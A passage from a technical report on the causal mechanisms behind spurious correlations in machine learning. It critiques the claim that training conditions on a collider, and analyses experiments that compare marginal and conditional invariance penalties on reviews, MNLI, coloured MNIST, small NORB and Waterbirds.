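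Reweighting worked in the collider dataset because it used outside knowledge, namely that S and Y were independent fair coins before the filter. Known selection probabilities can serve the same purpose, since weighting each sample by 1/P(K = 1 | S, Y) reverses the filter as long as that probability is never zero. Bareinboim and colleagues note that such probabilities are often unavailable. Similarly, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that methods for adapting a model to a target population typically need data from that population on the variables that caused the shift, which medical researchers rarely have.

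A third option is to measure some variables in the whole population. Suppose a film's quality affects its number of reviews only through the size of its audience, W, and box-office records cover all films. Then Y ⊥ K | X, W, and Theorem 2 of Bareinboim and colleagues gives

P(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, K = 1) P(w | x).

The first factor comes from the selected films and the second from the complete records. If quality affected inclusion directly, for instance because an editor picked films by their rating, no such W would exist.

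Selection can leave some quantities unchanged even when it changes P(y | x). With the lopsided filter above, the odds of Y = 1 went from 3 to 4.5 at C = 1 and from 1/3 to 1/2 at C = 0, but their ratio stayed at 9. Because this odds ratio is unchanged, medical researchers can learn from case-control studies, which recruit people based on whether they have a disease. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the odds ratio from selected data. A classifier's training data can therefore show how strongly C affects the odds of each label while giving the wrong probabilities.

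Real datasets can combine a filter with a fork. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias and Confounding* (2025) derives assumptions under which both problems can be solved together using extra variables measured outside the selected sample.

A fork alone requires different information. If the distribution of L changes between domains, the learner needs the new distribution, and a variable that L influences, called a proxy, can help to estimate it. In the fork dataset, S is a perfect proxy because it equals L. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) shows that, with a discrete L and data from several domains, observing only the proxy in the new domain can be enough to identify the effect of X on Y there.

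Such methods usually require the proxy to distinguish all the values of L. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) relaxes this requirement by grouping together the values of L that produce the same distribution of the proxy. The proxy can show how common each group is in the new domain, though not which value within a group applies. Under the paper's assumptions, these group frequencies are enough to determine a single robust predictor.

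## The argument that training itself conditions on a common effect

So far, the collider has been a filter K applied before training. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) place the collider inside the model. They argue that the label and the spurious feature both influence the embedding H, that training conditions on H, and that a collider is therefore the right causal model for domain generalisation. If they are right, we could choose between a fork and a collider without knowing how the data was collected.

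Nobody seems to have published a reply to the argument, although later papers such as *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cite it. The objections below are therefore this report's own, except where a source is cited.

### Graphs of data generation and graphs of learning

The graphs in the previous sections describe how data arise, so in coloured MNIST the digit C and the colour S have arrows into the image X. A network works in the opposite direction, extracting features from the image. Qin and colleagues say that earlier researchers overlooked this difference, and they draw C ← X → S to show the digit and the colour as functions of the image. They add C → Y, because the digit determines the label, and a dashed line between S and Y for a correlation of unknown origin.

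They then replace the dashed line in one of two ways:

- **Fork:** S ← L → Y, as before.
- **Collider:** S → H ← Y, where training conditions on H. The embedding also has an arrow from C, so H = f(C, S, Y, noise), and the network computes its prediction from H.

Reversing the arrows changes what an intervention means. In the data-generation graph, do(S = red) changes the image, whereas in the learning graph it changes only the extracted colour.

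This creates a problem for the fork, because an image's colour is fixed once the image exists, and a hidden rule about colours can no longer affect what a network extracts from it. The rule has to act on the image itself, so the graph needs L → X instead of L → S. This opens the path C ← X ← L → Y, and the graph no longer separates C from L. A data-generation graph avoids this because the digit and the colour are separate variables before the image exists, so L can influence one without the other.

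The dashed line could also stand for a direct arrow. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that Y → S or S → Y might hold in coloured MNIST, but they exclude both using Judea Pearl's definition of spurious correlation. Applied to their graph, the definition requires first that the image X dep
ends on S but not on Y among samples with the same C, and second that C depends on Y but not on S among samples with the same X. The original coloured MNIST fails the first requirement. Its colours copy a noisy label, so among images of the same digit, the colour helps to predict the label. Qin and colleagues derive the required independences from a graph that has no arrow between S and Y, so they assume what they set out to show.

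### The case against the fork

With only two candidates left, the argument against the fork has four steps:

1. In the fork graph, C → Y is unconfounded, which means that P(Y | do(C)) = P(Y | C). Apart from the arrow itself, the only path from C to Y is C ← X → S ← L → Y, and the collider S blocks it.
2. By Theorem 1 of the paper, if C → Y is unconfounded in every domain, then E[Y | C] is the same in every domain. Qin and colleagues equate this with successful generalisation.
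3. ERM fails to generalise on a biased version of coloured MNIST. In the training set, 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green, while the test set has no such bias. ERM scored over 95% when training and test data had the same distribution, but its accuracy fell sharply when only the training data were biased.
4. The fork therefore cannot be the right model.

Step 1 is correct for the graph as drawn, but step 2 also needs the assumption that P(L) is the same in every domain. Theorem 1 is proved by showing that C and S are independent in every domain when C is set at random, and concluding that E[Y | C] cannot vary. The proof leaves out L, and in the fork dataset of the previous section E[Y | C] changed when P(L) did. Qin and colleagues describe L as a "domain-specific rule", which suggests that it does vary.

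The largest gap is between steps 3 and 4. Theorem 1 concerns a predictor that uses C alone, while ERM trains on the whole image and can use S too. Suppose that C and L are independent fair coins, that S equals L, and that Y copies C with probability 0.4 and L with probability 0.6. When C and S disagree, S equals Y 60% of the time, so the most accurate predictor outputs S and scores 80%. Now suppose that in a new domain S is instead an independent fair coin and everything else stays the same. The predictor that outputs S drops to 50%, while one that outputs C scores 70% in both domains.

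Throughout this example, C → Y is unconfounded, P(L) does not change, and E[Y | C] is the same in both domains. Theorem 1 holds and ERM still fails, so the failure of ERM is not evidence against the fork. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) also predicts this failure. In its model of recommender systems, a confounder links the user's response to item attributes that do not cause that response, and a standard predictor learns the resulting spurious correlation.

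The experiment has another weakness as a test of the fork. If the code coloured each digit to match its label, as the original benchmark does, then the label caused the colour, and neither a fork nor a collider describes the data.

The digit also seems to have been the better cue. ERM scored over 95% without a shift, which suggests that the digit predicts the label in at least that share of images, compared with 90% for colour. If so, the most accurate rule would follow the digit when the two cues disagree, even on the biased training data. ERM would then have failed because the network did not find the best predictor for its training distribution, perhaps because colour is easier to learn than shape. A graph of C, S and Y cannot explain such a failure, regardless of the direction of its arrows.

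### The embedding as a collider

After rejecting the fork, Qin and colleagues turn to the path C ← X → S → H ← Y. Conditioning on the collider H opens this path and confounds C → Y. They conclude from Theorem 1 that the model can't generalise.

That last inference requires an unconfounded C → Y to be necessary for generalisation, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. A filter that works the same way in every domain, for instance, can distort P(Y | C) by the same amount everywhere, which leaves the relation confounded in their sense but stable.

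A more basic difficulty is that the correlation between S and Y exists before the embedding does. Anyone can count the red zeros and green ones in a training set before a network exists. H may help explain how a network uses the correlation, but it can't be the source. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) separates the data-generating process, which produces the examples, from learning, which then recovers a conditional distribution from them.

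#### How a label could reach its own embedding

The collider also requires an arrow from Y to H, which the usual definition of an embedding does not include. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, for example, defines a representation as a function of the input alone. A trained network computes H from the image X and its weights θ, so a sample's label can affect H only by affecting the weights during training, along Y → θ → H. This path is absent at test time, because the network computes H for a new image without its label.

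Research on memorisation measures something close to this route. *SoK* (2023), a review of that research, gives a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

memorisation of sample i = expected performance on i when i is in the training set − expected performance on i when it is not.

This removes the whole sample, not just its label, but a network whose embeddings reflected individual labels should still have a high value. The effect can be substantial. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimated it for Pythia, a family of language models, and found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models.

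A network that relied on memorisation, however, would do well on its training samples and worse on new samples from the same domain. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, ERM scored over 95% on new samples from the same distribution and failed only when the colours changed. This suggests that the correlation in the training data caused the failure, rather than any influence of a label on its own embedding.

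#### Whether adjusting for S would help

Suppose that H does have arrows from C, S and Y, and that training conditions on it. Qin and colleagues propose to remove the confounding by adjusting for S. This means estimating the relation between C and Y separately for each value of S and then averaging:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_s P(Y | C, S = s) P(S = s).

Adjusting for S blocks the path through S, but conditioning on H also opens C → H ← Y, which does not pass through S. Qin and colleagues omit this path from the reduced graph they use for the analysis, although their equation for H includes both C and Y.

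For example, let C, S and Y be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, so that C has no effect on Y, and let H be their sum. Among samples with H = 2 and S = 1, exactly one of C and Y is 1, so we can infer Y exactly from C, even with S held fixed.

Another problem with the adjustment formula is that it omits H. If we don't condition on H, the only open path from S to Y in the collider graph runs through C, so P(Y | C, S) equals P(Y | C) and adjusting for S changes nothing. If we do condition on H, every probability in the formula should be conditional on H, and the coin example shows that the answer can then be badly wrong. The backdoor criterion, which Qin and colleagues cite to justify the formula, also forbids conditioning on any effect of C, including H.

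### Training that does condition on a common effect

Some training procedures condition on a collider. *Uncovering and Fixing Collider Bias in Bayesian PINNs* (Obermayr and Peharz, 2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which fit a trajectory to measurements while keeping it close to a differential equation. The Bayesian version usually starts with independent prior distributions for the physical parameters λ, such as friction, and the trajectory parameters θ, such as network weights. Together, these parameters determine the residual r, which measures how far the trajectory violates the equation. The method then treats r = 0 as an observation, which conditions on the collider r in λ → r ← θ.

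The consequence is a bias that Obermayr and Peharz can write down. Compared with a model in which the physics generates the trajectory, conditioning on r = 0 multiplies the posterior probability of λ by a factor proportional to

Z_λ = ∫ exp(−E(θ, λ)) p(θ) dθ,

where E(θ, λ) grows with the squared residuals. Z_λ is large when many trajectories nearly satisfy the equation, so the method favours less restrictive physics. In a simulation of a damped oscillator with 40 noisy measurements, it underestimated the ratio of damping to mass by about two posterior standard deviations, even though the priors peaked at the true values. In dissipative systems, the error also grows with the length of the recording, relative to the width of the posterior. Replacing the collider with a chain from physics to trajectory to measurements removes the bias, at a higher computational cost.

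Here, an explicit term in the objective conditions on r by holding it near a known value. ERM has no comparable term for H. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and H can differ from sample to sample.

A generator of synthetic data can also condition on a collider. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) examines TabPFN, which can generate a table one column at a time. If the model generates a common effect before its two independent causes, it draws each cause conditional on the effect, and the causes can be correlated in the generated table. This would create a spurious correlation absent from the original data, whereas Qin and colleagues do not show that ERM does so.

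Other researchers have drawn graphs of the learning process without an arrow from a sample's label to its embedding. In *Distilling Causal Effect of Data in Class-Incremental Learning*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2021) study a network that learns new classes in stages and forgets the old ones. If we run a new image through the old network, its feature depends on both the image and the old training data, so the feature is a collider of the two. Hu and colleagues deliberately condition on it by grouping new images that have similar features in the old network. This makes the old data and the new images dependent, so the old data can influence the new network without being stored. The method improved several existing methods by 0.72% to 9.06%. *Balancing the Causal Effects in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) also draws the features as effects of the input.

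A graph of learning can also contain a fork. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained language models on strings from probabilistic automata, which are simple random generators of text. The automaton is a common cause of the training set and the model's measured performance, because it determines the training set and also affects performance directly as the standard against which they score the model. They compared training sets that happened to contain a given number of examples of a task with training sets they had forced to contain that number. In one of their three settings, the relation between the number of examples and performance even reversed between the two kinds of training set. *CGRL* (2026) reports a fork among learned representations, where one drives two others.

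Recent work on spurious correlation still uses the latent common cause too. *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026), for instance, uses one to explain why detectors of faked faces rely on identity and background.

### Charitable readings

One way to defend the arrow from Y to H is to read Y as all the training labels together. Those labels do shape the embedding, since the network would have been less likely to encode colour if colour had been unrelated to the labels in the training set. On this reading, the arrow describes how a correlation in the data enters the network, which is a reasonable subject for a causal graph. But it doesn't explain why the correlation is in the data, which could still be due to the fork, the filter or the label-to-feature effect.

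Qin and colleagues are also right that learning a representation can introduce bias that the data-generation graph doesn't show. *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) derives one such bias. Researchers estimating an effect often reweight their samples to make two groups comparable. If they compute the weights from a representation that has lost relevant information from the full input, the estimate can be biased. This bias comes from what H leaves out, so it doesn't require H to be a collider.

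The strongest version of the argument replaces H with the selection variable K. A dataset really is conditioned on K, and both S and Y can affect which cases enter it. *A Generative Approach for Treatment Effect Estimation under Collider Bias* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of selection to out-of-distribution problems by treating the selected and unselected parts of a population as two environments. The path becomes C ← X → S → K ← Y. If C has no arrow of its own into K, adjusting for S blocks this path and leaves no second path, such as C → H ← Y, open.

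Even so, the adjustment formula can give the wrong answer, because a filter that depends on Y distorts the relation between C and Y within each value of S. In the collider dataset from the previous section, P(Y = 1 | C) is 0.75 for C = 1 and 0.25 for C = 0, both before and after the filter, so the effect of C is 0.5. Adjusting for S changes these numbers:

- For C = 1: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
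- For C = 0: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The estimated effect shrinks to 0.4. But the odds ratio between C and Y is 9, its true value, both among samples with S = 1 and among those with S = 0. Separating the samples by S therefore recovers the odds ratio, even though averaging the probabilities does not recover the effect. If the image had already linked C and S before the filter, as in the graph that Qin and colleagues draw, the unadjusted odds ratio would generally have been wrong too, which would be a good reason to separate the samples by S.

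Recovering the effect itself requires additional data or assumptions. Li and colleagues use a small representative sample to help generate the missing, unselected data. *Learning Shadow Variable Representation for Treatment Effect Estimation Under Collider Bias* relies on "shadow variables", which are related to the outcome but independent of selection once we know the other observed variables. Finding a shadow variable normally takes expert knowledge, so the paper proposes a way to learn a representation that can serve as one.

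### Why adjusting for S is wrong under the fork

Qin and colleagues are right that the choice of mechanism determines whether to adjust for S. Under their fork, estimating the effect of C on Y requires no adjustment, and adjusting for S creates a bias. S is a collider on the path C ← X → S ← L → Y, so conditioning on it opens the path, which was closed. Statisticians call this M-bias because the path looks like the letter M if we draw X and L above the other three variables.

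Suppose X and L are independent fair coins, C = X and Y = L. Changing C does nothing to Y, so the true effect is 0. Let S be 1 with probability 0.9 if X and L are both 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Out of every 40 samples, the expected counts are:

| C | Y | S = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Without adjustment, Y is 1 in half of the samples with C = 1 and half of those with C = 0, which correctly gives an effect of 0.

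Among the 12 samples with S = 1, the share with Y = 1 is 0.9 for C = 1 and 0.5 for C = 0, an apparent effect of +0.4. Among the 28 samples with S = 0, the shares are 0.1 and 0.5, an apparent effect of −0.4. Since S is 1 in 30% of samples, the adjusted estimate is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.16.

An analyst who adjusted for S would conclude that C makes Y less likely, although C has no effect on Y. More data would not help, because these are the exact proportions in the population. Adjusting for L would give the correct answer of 0, and Qin and colleagues make the same point about a similar graph in their appendix. However, the analyst cannot adjust for L because it is latent.

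As further evidence against the fork, they cite the higher accuracy of a weighted estimator that adjusts for S. But M-bias is an error in an estimated effect and need not reduce accuracy. In this example, C carries no information about Y, so a predictor that uses only C is right half the time whether or not the analyst adjusts for S.

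## Experiments in which the mechanism is known

Researchers who create a spurious correlation themselves know where it came from, so they can compare a constraint that fits the mechanism with one that does not. Veitch and colleagues did this with text in 2021, and Kaur and colleagues did it with synthetic data and images in 2022. Both studies found that the wrong constraint can do real harm. But the programs that built the data do not always create the mechanism that the theory describes, and hidden common causes are rare among them:

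| Data | What links S to Y | Mechanism | Constraint that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slab, three versions | Equations | Label-to-feature effect, fork or collider | Depends on the version |
| Reviews with a planted token | Resampling by token and rating | Collider | Conditional |
| Reviews, predicting a clothing tag | Resampling by rating and tag | Collider | Conditional |
| Reviews, predicting helpfulness | A vote threshold that depends on the rating | S → Y | Marginal |
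| MNLI sentence pairs | Annotators write negations to express contradiction | Label-to-feature effect | Conditional |
| Coloured MNIST | The colour copies the label | Label-to-feature effect | Conditional |
| Small NORB | The lighting depends on the object's category | Label-to-feature effect | Conditional |
| Waterbirds | The background depends on the bird's type | Label-to-feature effect | Conditional |

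Unlike the other datasets in this section, MNLI already contained its correlation. It is included because the instructions to the annotators make the mechanism fairly clear.

### Synthetic data with all three mechanisms

The slab data include a label-to-feature effect, a fork and a filter for comparison. Each input has two numbers, C and S. The label depends on C through a series of bands, or slabs, so no single cut-off on C separates the classes. The label's relation to S is closer to linear. Neural networks tend to learn linear relations first, so they may rely on S even when C would predict the label better in a new domain.

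Kaur and colleagues generated one version of the data for each mechanism and trained networks under different constraints. Accuracy in the unseen domain was highest with the constraint derived from the correct causal graph. This is the most direct test of their theorem that no fixed constraint suits every mechanism, because the task stays much the same while the source of the correlation changes.

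The fork version has a convenient test domain, in which the common cause L no longer affects the label. In the binary fork dataset from the section on proofs, the equivalent change would be to let Y copy a new coin flip wherever it used to copy L. C would still match the label 75% of the time, while S would drop from 75% to 50%, so a model that ignores S would be the better choice. In a real fork, L may still affect the label but become more common, which also changes the relation between C and Y. A test domain that removes L's effect on Y doesn't test how well the marginal constraint handles that change.

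The slab data also contain C and S as separate numbers, whereas a network given a photograph or a review must first extract them from the pixels or text.

### A token planted in product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the distribution of predictions would also make individual predictions stable. They needed pairs of texts that differed only in S, so they added to the texts an S that a program could swap.

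One experiment used the first twenty tokens of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with Y = 1 for a rating of four or five stars. A fair coin S, flipped for each review, determined the suffix added to the words "and" and "the": "xxxxx" if S was 1 and "yyyyy" if it was 0. The suffix was therefore independent of the rating at first. The reviews were then resampled so that S and Y agreed in only 30% of them and half of the ratings were positive. This left 13,315 reviews for training and 3,699 for testing.

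The last step makes this a true collider, because the suffix and the rating together determine which reviews stay. The prediction is anti-causal, as with film ratings, so the conditional constraint is appropriate.

A model can predict the rating with 70% accuracy from the suffix alone by guessing the opposite of S. This makes the suffix a useful cue, since the model sees only twenty tokens of the review itself. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT many times, with penalty strengths between 0 and 128, then swapped the suffixes in each text and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The share of changed predictions fell to 1.4% with the conditional penalty, while the lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%.

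Those two figures make the marginal penalty look better than it was. Strong marginal penalties made BERT less sensitive to the suffix, but they also made it very inaccurate on data like its training set. Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that gives every review the same rating is also insensitive to the suffix.

Some arithmetic shows why the marginal constraint is so expensive here. Among reviews with S = 1, 30% are positive, and among reviews with S = 0, 70% are. The constraint forces the model to call the same share q of both groups positive. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the model must be wrong on at least q − 0.3 of the first group and 0.7 − q of the second, which averages to 0.2 for every such q. Values outside this range are worse. So even a model that somehow knew every rating could score at most 80%. For any balanced binary S and Y that agree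 in a share a of the samples, the cap is

1 − |2a − 1| / 2.

It equals 60% when they agree in 90% of samples and 50% when they always agree.

To reach the cap, the model has to compensate by using S, as in the collider dataset. With q = 0.5, for instance, it must label an extra 20% of the reviews with S = 1 as positive and an extra 20% of those with S = 0 as negative. The conditional constraint doesn't have this side effect, because a model that predicted every rating correctly would satisfy it exactly.

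### Clothing tags and helpful votes

A planted suffix is artificial, so Veitch and colleagues also ran two experiments with sentiment, a feature of real reviews. S is whether the reviewer's rating was low (one or two stars) or high (four or five), a proxy for the sentiment of the text. In one experiment, the model predicts whether the product has the category tag "Clothing". In the other, it predicts whether readers found the review helpful.

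The clothing task is anti-causal, because the product shapes what people write about it. Veitch and colleagues randomly selected a subset of reviews so that rating and tag agreed 30% of the time, which again makes selection a collider. The training set had 157,616 reviews.

The helpfulness task is causal. It was meant to represent a fork, but the program that built it did something else. It counted the votes V for each review and set

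Y = 1 if V > T_S, and 0 otherwise,

where the threshold T_S depends on the rating. Veitch and colleagues chose the two thresholds so that about 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones counted as helpful. Suppose a positive review needed more than five votes and a negative one more than one (invented numbers). Then a review with three votes would be helpful if it was negative and unhelpful if it was positive. Changing the rating while keeping the votes would change the label. In a fork, changing S leaves Y alone, so this construction is S → Y.

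This makes little difference to the choice of penalty, because C and S are still independent, as they are in the fork. The path between them is now C → Y ← S, which the collider Y blocks. The binary fork dataset would contain the same samples if S had caused Y directly, because S was equal to L, and a learner has access only to the samples. The experiment can therefore test whether the marginal penalty suits data with this pattern, but not what happens when a hidden cause changes between domains.

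The procedure also filters out some reviews. Many reviews have no helpful votes, and the program randomly drops some of these when too few reviews have votes to reach the target. Votes may well depend on both the content and the sentiment of a review. If they do, dropping reviews without votes conditions on a common effect of C and S, which makes C and S slightly dependent. The helpfulness data would then slightly violate the marginal constraint.

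#### Swapping adjectives

Veitch and colleagues approximated the same review in the opposite mood by replacing each adjective on a list of positive adjectives with a random one from a list of negative ones, and vice versa. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

In both tasks, the matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were without any penalty. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, since 70% of the positive reviews in the training data lack the tag and 70% of the negative ones have it.

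The conditional penalty can fail in a different way in the helpfulness task. If the text revealed the vote count and the rating exactly, a model could predict the label perfectly. It would then satisfy the conditional constraint, because its output would be constant among samples with the same label. But it would still depend heavily on the rating, which sets the threshold, so the penalty would not discourage it from using S. With less informative text, the penalty could instead destroy useful information, as it did in the binary fork dataset, where the model did no better than guessing.

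#### Changing the correlation at test time

Veitch and colleagues next used the same procedures to build test sets in which rating and label agreed more often than the 30% in training. A model that predicts the opposite of the rating would be 70% accurate when agreement is 30%, as in training, and 20% accurate when agreement is 80%.

The unpenalised models learned to use sentiment, and their accuracy dropped steeply as agreement rose. In the helpfulness task, it was below chance at 80% agreement. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy outside the training distribution in both tasks. As expected, it somewhat lowered accuracy on data like the training set, where a review's sentiment helped to predict the label.

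The theory predicts this result for the clothing task, because the data are anti-causal and the labels are balanced in every test set. The helpfulness result falls slightly outside the theory, because the causal theorem requires the effects of C and the hidden cause to be additive, and a threshold on a vote count doesn't generally have that form. When the thresholds change, the chance that a review with given content counts as helpful can change too. The marginal penalty still helped, which suggests that it can work under modest violations of the theorem's conditions.

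### Negation in sentence pairs

In MNLI, the multi-genre natural language inference dataset, each example consists of two sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the second sentence contains a negation such as "not", the label is much more likely to be "contradiction". A model can exploit this without comparing the two sentences.

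The annotators were told to write text that matched a given label, so the label came first and influenced their choice of words. For example, an easy way to contradict "The shop opened early" is to write "The shop did not open early". The task is therefore anti-causal, with a label-to-feature effect. Veitch and colleagues treat the presence of a negation word as a proxy for the writer's intention to use one.

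Veitch and colleagues split the data into six groups, one for each combination of label and negation, and recorded the lowest accuracy in any group. They had no test sets with a chosen level of agreement, because nobody planted this correlation. A model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on one group, such as contradictions without a negation.

The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did no better than no penalty. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every example. That answer is right for every example in two of the six groups and wrong for every example in the other four, so worst-group accuracy was zero.

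I find this the most persuasive of the text results, because the correlation arose in ordinary annotation work and the mechanism is still reasonably certain. However, the conditional constraint would also fit a fork or a filter in an anti-causal task, so the result supports the choice of constraint but provides little evidence about how the negations got there.

### Digits, toys and birds

The image experiments of Kaur and colleagues include features that the label affects and features that vary independently of it. None of the experiments contains a fork, and any filters they use represent an effect of the label.

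On coloured MNIST, ERM scored 30.9% in the test domain and IRM scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. CACM, which here uses the conditional constraint, scored 70.4%, close to the 75% that a model that ignores colour can reach in the original design.

These three methods differ in more than their constraints. CACM received the colour of every training image, whereas IRM was designed to work from domain labels alone and ERM uses neither. The results also depend on details of the set-up, as ERM's 30.9% is well above the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported when they introduced the benchmark.

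Small NORB allows a cleaner comparison. It contains photographs of toys in five categories, such as animals and cars, taken under different lighting and from different angles. Lighting is correlated with category in this experiment, and both constraints use the recorded lighting as S. The marginal constraint, H ⊥ S, gave an accuracy of 72.7%. The constraint H ⊥ S given Y and E, which compares embeddings only among images with the same label from the same domain, gave 85.4%. The 12.7-point difference reflects conditioning on both the label and the domain, but only conditioning on the label distinguishes a label-to-feature effect from a fork.

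The wrong constraint also did more harm as Kaur and colleagues strengthened the penalty, with accuracy eventually falling below 40%. This can happen because the constraint caps accuracy. If each of five equally common categories had its own lighting, a model whose predictions were independent of lighting would also make predictions independent of category, and would be right 20% of the time. The closer the correlation is to this extreme, the closer a strictly enforced marginal constraint brings the model to guessing on its training data. With a weak penalty, the same constraint could look unhelpful rather than harmful, so a comparison at one penalty strength can be misleading.

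The mechanism in small NORB depends on how literally we read the construction, but the conditional constraint fits either way. The photographs already existed, so an experimenter can make lighting depend on category only by choosing which photographs to include, and that is a filter. If the full collection contains every toy under every kind of light, then picking a category first and a suitable photograph second produces the same dataset as filtering by both category and lighting.

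In Waterbirds, the label affects the background more literally, because the dataset's makers cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. CACM again achieved the highest accuracy, using the conditional constraint that suits this construction.

#### Two spurious features at once

Kaur and colleagues also combined several shifts in one dataset. A digit's colour could follow the label, for example, while its rotation varied independently of the label from one domain to another. Existing algorithms lost even more accuracy on such data than on data with a single shift.

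The case for choosing constraints by mechanism is stronger here. Either the marginal or the conditional constraint suits rotation, but only the conditional one suits colour, so an algorithm that applies the marginal constraint to every feature would use the wrong one for colour. CACM can apply a different constraint to each feature.

### White trucks and other buses

A more recent controlled experiment concerns object detection for self-driving cars. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, studied detectors that learn from one domain and must work in others. Many buses and trucks in their driving images are white, and existing detectors often mistook white vehicles for trucks.

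One experiment used cropped images of buses and trucks, excluding those with many other objects, to build four training sets with increasingly strong links between colour and category. The probability that a truck was white was 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9. As this probability rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks on the equally biased test data rose by 4.2%, but average precision for trucks on the original test data, which lacked the added bias, fell by 21%. Average precision penalises both missed trucks and other objects labelled as trucks, so a detector that labels white buses as trucks scores lower.

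The description of the biased sets is hard to interpret. It states that a share p of trucks is white and a share 1 − p of buses is not white. Taken literally, this means that buses are white as often as trucks, so colour carries no information about the category. The authors presumably meant that a share 1 − p of buses is white. If trucks and buses were equally common, colour alone would then identify the category with probability p, which is consistent with accuracy rising on the biased test data.

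The mechanism is also unclear, because Li and colleagues state the target proportions but not how they reached them. The correlation comes from a collider if they selected images of vehicles that already had the right colour, but from a label-to-feature effect if they recoloured vehicles to match their category. Selection would also make the result harder to interpret. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.9 cuts the share of trucks that aren't white from 25% to 10%, so some of the drop in performance on the original test data could come from having fewer such trucks to learn from, especially if the training sets differed in size.

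The proposed method assumes a fork, but neither construction is one. To adjust for a confounder with values z, the method attaches trainable vectors called visual prompts to a frozen image network and treats them as stand-ins for z. The argument assumes that the largest components of the network's attention matrix carry the causal features and the smaller ones carry the spurious features. There is little reason to expect this in the colour experiment, where 90% of trucks are white and 90% of buses are not. Colour is a strong and simple signal there, so I expect it to be among the largest components.

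In a separate test, detectors trained on clear daytime scenes were tested in fog, rain and darkness. The method did well, averaging 60.7% across the source and target conditions. But a version without the visual prompts reached 54.3%, compared with 34.2% for the original baseline, so most of the improvement came from using a stronger pretrained network. Better detection in the rain is also no evidence that a hidden common cause made trucks white. Li and colleagues describe the colour test as preliminary. It shows that detectors rely more on colour as the correlation grows, but it does not compare constraints for different mechanisms.

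### From BERT to current language models

The experiments on mismatched penalties are several years old, and BERT is small by current standards. Larger models might rely on S less because they extract C better. They could also be better at detecting subtle forms of S, such as sentiment that survives a swap of adjectives. The proofs do not depend on model size, but the harm a wrong penalty does in practice surely depends on what the model can extract from its input.

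Some of these methods are now used in language-model alignment. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies an MMD penalty to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. One spurious feature is response length, since a reward model can learn to favour long responses whatever their quality. Length takes too many values to compare just two groups, so the method sorts responses by length into M bins and sums the MMD between the reward distributions of every pair of bins (45 pairs for ten bins).

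Equalising rewards across response lengths is the marginal constraint, extended to many values of S. It fits if the quality of a response is independent of its length and raters just like long answers, or if a hidden common cause links length to approval. People usually judge a response after reading it, so the task is plausibly causal. But careful answers may be longer because they contain more of what the user needs. C and S would then be dependent, and equalising rewards would discard information about quality. An experimenter who plants a token knows that it is unrelated to quality, but the same assumption about length has to be justified.

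Spurious correlations can also enter during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical and empirical account of how this happens, and proposes a way to remove the correlations while keeping the underlying latent factors in the model. This method outperformed earlier ones on real fine-tuning tasks. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) addresses the property that Veitch and colleagues defined. To learn whether a mismatched constraint harms these models as much as it harmed BERT, researchers would need to train them on data with a known mechanism, once with the right penalty and once with the wrong one.

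### Why laboratory forks are rare

A controlled experiment can show that a mismatched constraint does harm, because the experimenter can change only the penalty while keeping the model and data fixed. The experiments on the reviews and small NORB come close to this. Such experiments can't show which mechanism is common outside the laboratory, because the experimenter chose the mechanism.

Convenience probably explains much of the choice. To create a label-to-feature effect, one needs only existing labels and a way to edit the input, such as a program that paints digits. To create a collider, one can discard samples. A fork is harder to create because the common cause must also influence the label. Anyone who starts with a finished set of labelled photographs must therefore change some of the labels or find a hidden variable that already affected them. Ahuja and colleagues built a confounded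 version of coloured MNIST, but this is easier with artificially labelled digits than with photographs of birds. Veitch and colleagues had to redefine what counted as a helpful review.

Benchmarks contain many spurious features caused by the label and few that share a latent common cause with it. Data from hospitals, websites and cameras may not contain the two kinds in the same proportions. A constraint may perform best on most benchmarks because features caused by the label are easy to create, for example by recolouring digits.

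## Statistical tests that try to tell the mechanism from data

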